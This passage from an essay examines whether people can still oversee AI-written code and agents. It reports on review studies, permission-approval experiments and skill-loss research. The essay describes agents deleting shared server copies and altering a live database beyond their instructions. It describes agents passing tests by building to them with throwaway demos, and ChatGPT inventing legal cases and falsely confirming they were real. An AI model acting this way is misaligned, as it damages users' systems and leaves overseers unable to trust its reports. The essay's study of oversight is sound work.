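He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

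| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The developers were producing 2.09 times their earlier output. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

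The percentages understate the change because there were also more pull requests, about 310 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more of this kind of review in total. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

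A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious problems. The researchers could see what reviewers wrote, but not how long they spent reading.

The volume of work and the company's own decisions explain the change better than too much trust in AI-written code does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to have a human reviewer. They also received about 9% more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers who were deferring to the AI would presumably have approved its code more quickly. Late in the study, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic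 approval, so its policy accounts for part of the missing human review.

### Why a flat revert rate says little

A study by He and colleagues found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. We might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting through more bad code. Programmers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

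A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, so very different situations can produce the same revert rate, as these invented figures show. In this example, authors correct every fault a reviewer catches, so all the changes are eventually merged.

| | Changes with a fault | Faults caught in review | Faulty changes merged | Share of these soon reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
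| Before AI | 10% | 60% | 4% | half | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 4% | half | 2% |
| Same code, weaker review, slower discovery | 10% | 20% | 8% | a quarter | 2% |

In the second case, reviewers catch far fewer faults but users are no worse off, because the code has improved. In the third, twice as many faults reach users, and people take longer to find them. That could happen if fewer people know the code well enough to recognise when it goes wrong.

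The merge rate is no more informative, because a high rate could mean that the code is good or that reviewers accept almost anything. The company could find out which by asking experienced programmers to recheck a random sample of the changes that colleagues had approved without comment. It could also plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

### A million pull requests in open-source projects

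One company with an unusual target may not be typical. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods: before it used generative AI for review, when its AI reviewers only commented on code, and when its AI agents could also look up the rest of the project and run tools.

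Review speed was measured as days from submission to decision per thousand lines of code. Reviews became faster in the agent period in two groups that together made up 78% of projects. The time fell from 8.5 days to about 6 in projects that adopted AI review gradually, and from 10.4 days to about 6 in those that adopted agents rapidly. Projects that had used the earlier AI reviewers heavily saw no significant change.

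To measure quality, Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", which are signs that a review process may be poor. They used six:

- The decision took more than two days.
- The same reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests.
- The change was longer than 500 lines.
- It went back and forth more than three times.
- It lacked a description or a link to the problem it addressed.
- Nobody but the author took part.

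After AI reviewers arrived, between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% for most kinds of review involving AI. Nearly all of the difference came from the smell for repeated reviewers, which applied to 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of those with the earlier AI reviewers and 53% of those with agents. An AI system that looks at every pull request in a project automatically counts as a repeated reviewer for every author. Relying on one reviewer may still narrow what a project notices, but the measure can't show that more faults got through.

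People's responses to code that an agent had already reviewed are a better clue. When an agent began the review, or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases and posted a summary. A person then typically added one short comment. In one example, a reviewer replied to an agent's summary of a bug fix that they could not reproduce the bug but that the change looked very reasonable. The project then merged it. The reviewer had looked at the change and accepted it without being able to confirm the fix, which is closer to deference than to inattention, although we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

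Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, also report that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research driven by AI models, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Comment counts cannot distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of will, since someone who no longer understands the code leaves the same record as someone who has stopped reading it because there is too much.

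### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Court filings make it easier to distinguish failing to check from no longer knowing how. AI systems sometimes invent legal cases, with names, dates and quotations. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database within a few minutes. Lawyers learn to do this as students, and it takes no fine judgement, so one who files an invented case almost certainly still knows how to check it.

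The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court fined two experienced lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited several non-existent decisions. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research. When he had doubts, he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. His colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cases.

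Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases, which was ignorance about the machine rather than a loss of legal skill. That excuse is less convincing now, because the case received worldwide publicity and many courts have since warned lawyers about the problem.

Such filings have kept coming. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case, so only those involving lawyers are good evidence of a lack of effort. The count doesn't show how common the failure is among lawyers, because it leaves out inventions that nobody caught, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked every citation. It could also rise just because more lawyers use AI, even if each checks as carefully as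 before.

Invented citations are also an unusually simple kind of fault. An AI system may instead cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, which a lawyer can notice only by reading and understanding the case. It may also overlook a decision that defeats the argument, and a lawyer may need to know the field already to notice the omission. Lawyers could miss these faults through a lack of effort, knowledge or both, and courts are less likely to remark on them.

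### How much can missing effort explain?

Heavier workloads could explain the thinner reviews at the company that doubled its output, even without any loss of knowledge. By the end, each reviewer was handling about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. If reviewers spent as many hours on review as before, they had a little over a third as much time for each line. Even reviewers who had lost no skill would find fewer faults at that pace.

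Experiments that compare people with and without AI give stronger evidence, because nobody loses a professional skill during a short test. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues had teams of researchers check published studies, and the teams without AI found significantly more major errors than the teams assisted by it. AI Frontiers reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse in several fields. An expert who judges a case correctly alone but wrongly after seeing the AI's answer has the necessary knowledge but fails to use it. This may be because people defer to the AI, though in a team with limited time, working with the AI may have left less time for checking.

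Researchers can also measure missing effort by giving people a reason to try harder. Shimabukuro (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people could consult an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They overrode its wrong answers 20% of the time without payment, and 42% of the time when they could earn money for being right. Payment therefore reduced how often people followed a wrong answer by more than a quarter. Since payment can't teach anyone the subject, these people must already have been able to doubt the answer.

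That quarter is probably a minimum, because a payment may not fully overcome people's reluctance to check or their trust in the machine. But people still followed most of the wrong answers, and some may have lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. The task also differed from reviewing professional work, where people have a reputation to protect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This supports the view that checking depends partly on motives, which an employer can change without retraining anyone.

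The evidence suggests that people could be reviewing AI-written work poorly without having lost any knowledge, but it does not show that they have kept it. The results of the code studies would be much the same if reviewers were short of time, had begun to forget how the program worked, or both. To find out how much forgetting contributes to poor reviewing, researchers would have to give reviewers enough time and a good reason to check, then see which faults they still miss.

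## Do people who let AI produce the work keep the knowledge to judge it?

A reviewer with plenty of time and a good reason to check can still miss a fault they don't know enough to recognise. According to Bainbridge's disuse premise, people who hand their work to AI should gradually lose their skill and knowledge. If the dependence premise is also right, they will get worse at judging what the AI produces.

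The danger varies from person to person. A programmer with twenty years' experience who now only reviews AI-written code may lose knowledge they already have. A trainee who has used AI since their first day may never acquire it. A designer who has AI write an app is working outside their own field and may not have meant to learn programming. Researchers know most about learners, because an experiment can show within an hour that someone has failed to learn something, whereas an expert may take years to forget what they know.

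### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 regular Python programmers to use Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a database. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

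Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and in the second they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the complete solution if asked.

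Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Debugging questions tested whether they could find and diagnose errors, code-reading questions whether they could tell what code does, and conceptual questions whether they understood the principles behind the library. Shen and Tamkin consider all three skills necessary for checking AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code, partly because anyone can quickly look up forgotten syntax.

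The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below about three-quarters of the people who worked without AI. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance (p = .39), but four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

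The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is tentative, but their explanation is plausible. Both groups had read a fair amount of Trio code, but the median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to understand it better to fix them. Error messages are a form of feedback, so this is close to Bainbridge's idea that knowledge develops through use with feedback. But the researchers did not vary the number of errors separately, and the AI users also spent less time actively coding.

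### Six ways of using the same assistant

The researchers watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by what they asked for.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
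| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing out code does not seem to teach much by itself.

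The two people who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it had the highest average score of any group. If that held for more people, Bainbridge would be wrong that people learn the work only by doing it, and reviewers could gain the knowledge they need by asking good questions about finished work.

Two people are too few to establish that, and the participants in all six groups chose their own way of working. Someone who asks conceptual questions may be a more curious or able programmer who would have scored well anyway. The experiment therefore shows that access to AI lowered the average score, but not that a person who delegated everything would have scored 69% by asking for explanations instead.

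### What can one hour show about a career?

Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks. *Opinionated Read*, a critique on the programming blog sicpers.info, reasonably questions what they would have remembered a day or a week later, and whether answering questions about a library is the same as being able to use it. The least experienced programmers' quiz scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but only about four people had one to three years' experience, far too few to detect any realistic difference. The result therefore doesn't support the blog's suggestion that AI did them no harm.

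It is hard to predict from a single session how the gap would develop. A developer who keeps working with Trio will probably run into the same errors eventually, and could catch up within weeks. But a developer who keeps delegating tasks to AI may never run into them, and the gap would then grow as colleagues without AI learned more. The researchers could distinguish these outcomes by giving both groups several more tasks over some months and testing them after each one.

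The participants also had little reason to learn the library. They received a flat fee of $150, the researchers asked them to work as fast as possible, and they would probably never need Trio again. People who will have to maintain their own code might ask for more explanations. But Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which need less human participation than a chat assistant, to reduce learning further, though they did not test this.

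Everyone in the experiment was learning something new, so it cannot show that experts forget what they already know. It supports only the part of the disuse premise about how knowledge forms. It also gives some support to the dependence premise, because people who did more of the work themselves were better at finding errors in similar code. Similarly, in the laboratory, people who had steered a cursor were later better at monitoring an autopilot that steered it.

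### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments disagree about whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several of them:

- Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone under supervision and without AI. Those who had had the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain was still there a week later.
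- Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved the essays of people in a study of 117, but made no detectable difference to how much they learned about the subject.
- In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, people did better while they had AI and then worse than others once they lost it, by about 0.42 standard deviations.

The first result is good evidence against the idea that AI assistance always prevents learning. The benefit also seems to depend on what people ask for. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, those who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. As with the six groups of programmers, people chose for themselves what to ask for, which weakens these comparisons. But separate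 experiments found a similar pattern, which is encouraging.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they did later on their own. Once AI was removed, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with. Still, a manager who judged trainees by their AI-assisted work would overestimate what they could do alone and would see no sign that they were not learning.

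*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), an experiment on essay writing, received much more publicity. In it, 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Critics have objected that the sample was small and came from a few universities around Boston. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which participants switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided. The quotation result also doesn't show that the ChatGPT users were unable to judge their essays, since a teacher may remember none of a student's sentences and still know what is wrong with the argument.

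### Developers who write less code

Experienced developers who use AI say their work is changing in the way Bainbridge described. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 took part both times. By the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and only 2% said they spent more. Their work had also shifted modestly from creating code towards checking it. The researchers propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI system, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

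On average, the engineers said they still spent about as much time as before on designing and debugging, which probably take more thought than writing routine code. Many said they handed over "boilerplate", the repetitive code that every program needs. If judging code depends mostly on skill in design and diagnosis, these engineers were still practising those skills. But the second survey took place before the past year's more independent coding agents became common, so engineers may delegate much more now.

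For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, between June and September 2026. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with 26 statements about programming with and without AI.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I write large blocks of original code from scratch | 3.44 | 3.52 |
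| I find and fix bugs in code | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| I use a debugger to step through code line by line | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over the code design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |

The averages for writing code were nearly identical even though 20 people agreed more strongly with the statement for programming with AI and 16 agreed less strongly. Another 12 gave the same answer. Some people may have counted code the AI wrote for them as their own, which would also help explain why these answers differ so much from those in the earlier survey. The result for fixing bugs is firmer, because a statistical test for equivalence indicated that any average change was small.

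If people fix as many bugs as before but step through the code much less, the AI is presumably doing more of the diagnosis. Stepping through a program is one of the main ways developers learn how it behaves, because they see what it does at each point. Like the maritime students whose tool diagnosed faults for them, developers who paste an error message into an AI system may be giving up practice in diagnosis and learning less from each bug they fix.

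### Reported loss and measured loss

Many developers believe that their skills are suffering. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. When asked which problems on a list they had experienced because of AI-generated code, 64.2% chose loss of skill or reduced problem-solving, and the same share chose reduced understanding of the generated code. One developer said in an interview that their level of thinking had dropped a lot.

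But 64.2% also said that AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts or technologies. Of the 137 respondents, 88 reported a loss of skill and 88 reported significant learning, so at least 39 must have reported both. A developer might, for example, learn a new programming language from an AI system while getting worse at working through a difficult bug alone. The survey cannot show how much of either took place, and Jahan and colleagues say that the answers do not establish measurable changes in ability.

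People can misjudge changes in their own skills. Some may tick "skill degradation" on a list because they have heard so much about it. Others may miss a real decline because they never work without the AI, much as some airline pilots overrated their hand-flying. Self-reports can still be informative. In the Trio experiment, the people without AI said they had learned more, and the quiz showed that they had. Several AI users said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to the library.

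The surveys are fairly good evidence that many developers are doing less of the work that used to keep their skills up, and that many are worried about it. None of the surveys tested whether developers had become worse at finding faults. The closest measured result for experienced professionals is the fall in detection among doctors who perform colonoscopies, and lost skill may not explain that fall.

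### Can other developers maintain the code?

Someone else may still be able to understand a program when its author no longer does. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to new participants, who developed it further without AI.

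The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original developer had used AI. Neither difference was significant, and a further analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was small and very uncertain. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that AI-assisted code is inevitably too messy for others to work on.

The experiment by Borg and colleagues does not show that the original developers had kept their knowledge, because it tested other people. Those people extended the code competently, but most of them had learned to program by doing it themselves. The experiment took place in late 2024, and Borg and colleagues note that it may be one of the last with a large sample of developers whom AI had not yet fundamentally affected. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on a first generation of operators whose skills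 were left over from manual work. If software companies were now relying on leftover skills too, the experiment would have produced much the same result.

The experiment is also mild evidence against Naur's view that programmers cannot properly take over a program without the people who built it, because the participants took over somebody else's work and added to it without much trouble. But Naur was concerned with large programs that several people modify for years. Repeating the experiment through ten rounds of changes, with a different developer each time, would test his view better.

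### Reviewers who have never worked without AI

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI on online forums, quotes a commenter who sees a "Catch-22" for the next generation. In the commenter's view, only experienced engineers can use AI well, but they have to gain that experience without AI doing all the work. If that is right, AI would take away the work through which engineers learn to supervise it.

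Early signs suggest a difference between generations of programmers. Mali and colleagues found that people with at least five years' experience saw a much larger contrast between programming with and without AI than people with less. The less experienced group contained only 14 people, 12 of whom had at most two years' experience of programming without AI. They may be less affected, or they may have done too little programming without AI to notice which practices they are missing, such as stepping through a program.

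*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer groups of learners practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI assistance. The change came from new learners joining, not from established users taking up AI, and it did not arise simply because the newcomers were less skilled. The paper does not claim that AI caused the shift.

Workers may also differ in how much help they get to make up for missing practice. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelance programmers are moving in the same direction as translators, many of whom now correct machine translations for lower pay. Clients treat checking as easier than producing, although catching a plausible-looking bug can take more experience than writing the code. Freelancers also usually get much less training and review from colleagues than programmers on a company's staff. The paper argues from incentives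 and offers little direct evidence on skill, but any loss of skill should show up early among freelancers.

### People working outside their own field

People who use AI to do work in an unfamiliar field have no old skill to lose, but they may not learn enough from the work to judge the result. In a study that Shen and Tamkin cite, Wiles and colleagues gave management consultants without a technical background AI to use on data science tasks. The consultants could do more with the AI, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had it, so Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

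Someone in this position can still check part of the work. Jahan and colleagues interviewed a frontend developer who had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technologies. The developer could verify that the program behaved as it should, but could not verify the code. Checking behavior may be enough for a small tool that one person uses for a week, but it is not enough for a system that handles customers' passwords, because a program can behave as it should and still be insecure.

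*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* describes a designer who used AI to build a complete app. The company then hired a freelance specialist to clean up the code, and the specialist removed more than 90 of the roughly 100 files. The designer could presumably judge how the app looked and worked, which was their own field, but apparently couldn't tell that nearly all of the code was unnecessary. This is a single story from an online forum, told by someone who found the code a mess.

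To avoid this situation, 19 of the 20 interviewed developers said they develop some understanding of an unfamiliar technology before they delegate work on it, most often by asking the AI for explanations. In the experiments, this habit was associated with better learning. But developers already know how programs work in general, which helps them tell whether they have understood an explanation. A designer or consultant without that knowledge may find the same explanation clear but be unable to notice what it leaves out.

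### The missing study

To find out whether reviewers lose the ability to judge, researchers would need to follow people for several years after they stop producing the work, and repeatedly test them without AI on work with planted errors. Existing studies do only part of this. Vella and Blincoe went back to the same engineers after only six months and reported the engineers' perceptions instead of test results. Their survey also asked about skills, but they have not yet published those answers. The Trio experiment had random assignment and a real test, but it lasted about an hour and involved people learning something new.

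A good study would start with experienced programmers who are about to move from writing code to reviewing AI-written code. Researchers would randomly choose which of them keep writing some code by hand. Every year, all of them would take a test in which they write some code themselves and review programs containing faults of known kinds, some visible in the code itself and others dependent on the rest of a large program. They would have plenty of time and earn money for each fault they found, so that a lack of effort could not explain a poor result.

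The combination of results would show which premise was at fault:

- If reviewers who had stopped writing code got worse at both writing it and finding faults, while those who kept writing did not, Bainbridge would be right on both counts.
- If they got worse at writing code but found as many faults as ever, the disuse premise would hold and the dependence premise would fail.
- If they got worse at neither, reviewing would seem to be enough practice in itself.

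The tests need not be large. Suppose that people who keep writing code find 70% of the faults and those who stop find 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 350 attempts to find a fault in each group, which 18 people could provide by checking for 20 faults each. They would probably need about three times as many people, because one person's results tend to be similar and some participants would drop out.

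Keeping the groups separate would be harder. In an early trial of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway during a single session. A company that wants to know what happens to its reviewers could begin more simply by testing them now, while many still remember how to do the work.

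## Does supervising an AI agent bring back the conditions of the control room?

An AI agent deletes files, sends emails and changes databases as it works, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has judged them, whereas a faulty contract or program does no harm while it waits for a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted parallel versions of a program from a shared server. Another tried to restructure a database in live use.

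Agents also work faster than people read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, where a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The two figures can't be combined exactly, because one is an average and the other is a median from a different sample, but few users can be reading everything as it appears.

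Suppose Dana's electricity company has an agent convert 100,000 live customer accounts to the new tariff system. After 60,000 accounts, Dana notices that the agent is charging customers twice for the day of the switch. If she lets it continue, it will repeat the error on more accounts, but if she stops it, only some accounts will have been converted, and she must find out which ones and whether any bills have gone out. Bainbridge's current-state premise mattered little when Dana had a day to review 400 lines of code, but now it applies to her almost as much as to Eric in his chemical plant.

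### Two jobs at once

People who use agents keep more of the work than Bainbridge's operators did. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. They must also watch the agent, and Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with this double role. The user wants a task done, but also has to grant permissions, judge whether each step is correct and safe, and foresee its consequences. Every refusal delays the user's own work, so the user has a reason to approve the agent's requests.

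Users seldom take over the work themselves. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Users wanted to do the next step themselves in only 7%. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 mostly very experienced developers who regularly used coding agents. One had found that correcting an agent that had gone wrong did not get it back on track, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

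The leftover-tasks premise therefore applies again, but taking over is easier. Unlike a pilot in mid-flight, a developer can restart from the beginning, as long as the agent has not yet changed anything that matters.

### Approving without reading

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

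Anthropic also reports a better test, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. They refused it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

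The decline looks like the vigilance decrement, but it explains only a small part of the problem. Mackworth's volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in their first half-hour, while these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands when they were still fresh. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

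There are reasons to treat the 13.6% figure with caution. Anthropic published it to justify making an automatic check, rather than human approval, the default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no code of their own to lose. The experiment also cannot distinguish between testers who did not look, those who assumed the agent had a good reason, and those who did not recognise the danger.

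Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer requests did not make people more careful. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

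The people with rules saw about 11 requests on average instead of 18, but their rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because even 18 requests are hardly enough to exhaust anyone. People who had set rules may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, although the two designs differed in too many ways for the experiment to show this.

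Some requests also don't contain enough information for a person to judge them, however closely they read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports only cover things that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works.

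Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan leaves more room for improvement than a single command, so we should expect some gap. But the difference also suggests that people have attention to spare and give it to decisions they understand and care about.

### Reading the plan in place of the actions

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it ran. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers think this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards.

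The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. A developer who has agreed on a plan can compare the agent's actions with it, much as a control room operator can compare a temperature with the curve it should follow.

But several developers checked the plan without comparing the agent's work to it. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, so they treated a good plan as evidence of good work. One of them had found that an agent left to itself on a long project would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere. That developer now gave agents detailed specifications and task lists, which works only if the agent follows them.

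Developers also relied on tests. One said that reading test results was easier than reading the code, and another thought that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes how relying on tests can fail. Researchers asked coding agents for a software library and gave some of them access to the tests. Those agents could pass by building what the tests checked into a throwaway demonstration, while the library itself was missing or unused. Agents without the tests built too little of the library. A passed test may therefore be weaker evidence about an agent's work than about a person's, particularly if the agent can see the test.

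The developers' third habit was to glance over summaries and lists of changes, and their fourth was to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Agents also left developers more distant from the code. One developer spent a long time working out where to make a very small change, something like a font size, because the agent had written the program. Others felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. In both cases, the developers lacked an up-to-date understanding of the program, the closest thing they have to a running picture.

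Not everyone worked like this. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where little could go wrong. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and people now give agents much longer tasks, which makes both watching and restarting harder.

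### Who should win a disagreement with an agent?

Bainbridge's argument that a machine can work too fast for a person to judge applies fully to AI agents, and having many agents at work makes the problem worse. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them all.

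Her authority argument applies here to only some decisions. An agent may know better than its user how to fix a bug, and a user who constantly overruled it would get worse results. But the user is the better judge of what they asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it began to delete the copies on a shared server as well. The user doesn't need to be a skilled programmer to know whether they meant to include those copies.

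This question is hard for automatic checkers. When Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its checker had let through, it found that the checker had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A person can still contribute something here that a better machine can't easily replace, provided the request shows them what is about to happen.

### Does overseeing an agent weaken the overseer?

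Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI wears down the attention, critical judgement and expertise that oversight requires. They add that this could also affect the agents. If a company trains its agent on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries more than correct work.

The evidence for the steps of this argument varies a good deal.

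| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The user is also the overseer | How the products work, and interviews with developers | Little needed |
| People stop reading requests | Approval rates, planted commands and users' own accounts | Research on medical alerts and security warnings |
| People lose track of the work | Interviews with developers | Experiments on situation awareness in other automated systems |
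| Overseers lose skill | Mostly users' own accounts | Research on older automation, and studies of people using chatbots |
| Poor approvals produce worse agents | None that shows the whole loop | Studies in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them |

The first two steps are well supported. The fourth matters most for Bainbridge's argument, but it rests largely on the studies of pilots, doctors and learners described earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment with coding agents, in which students completed their tasks better at first but understood the code less well. Those students were still learning, so the experiment doesn't show that experienced overseers forget what they know.

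The slogan also combines two processes, fatigue and loss of skill. Someone who has approved 200 requests by the afternoon may be too tired to read the next one, but will recover by the morning. Skill fades over months because a person has stopped doing the work, not because they oversee it. A developer who supervises agents for two hours a day and writes code for the other six might lose no skill. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend regular practice without AI.

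They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

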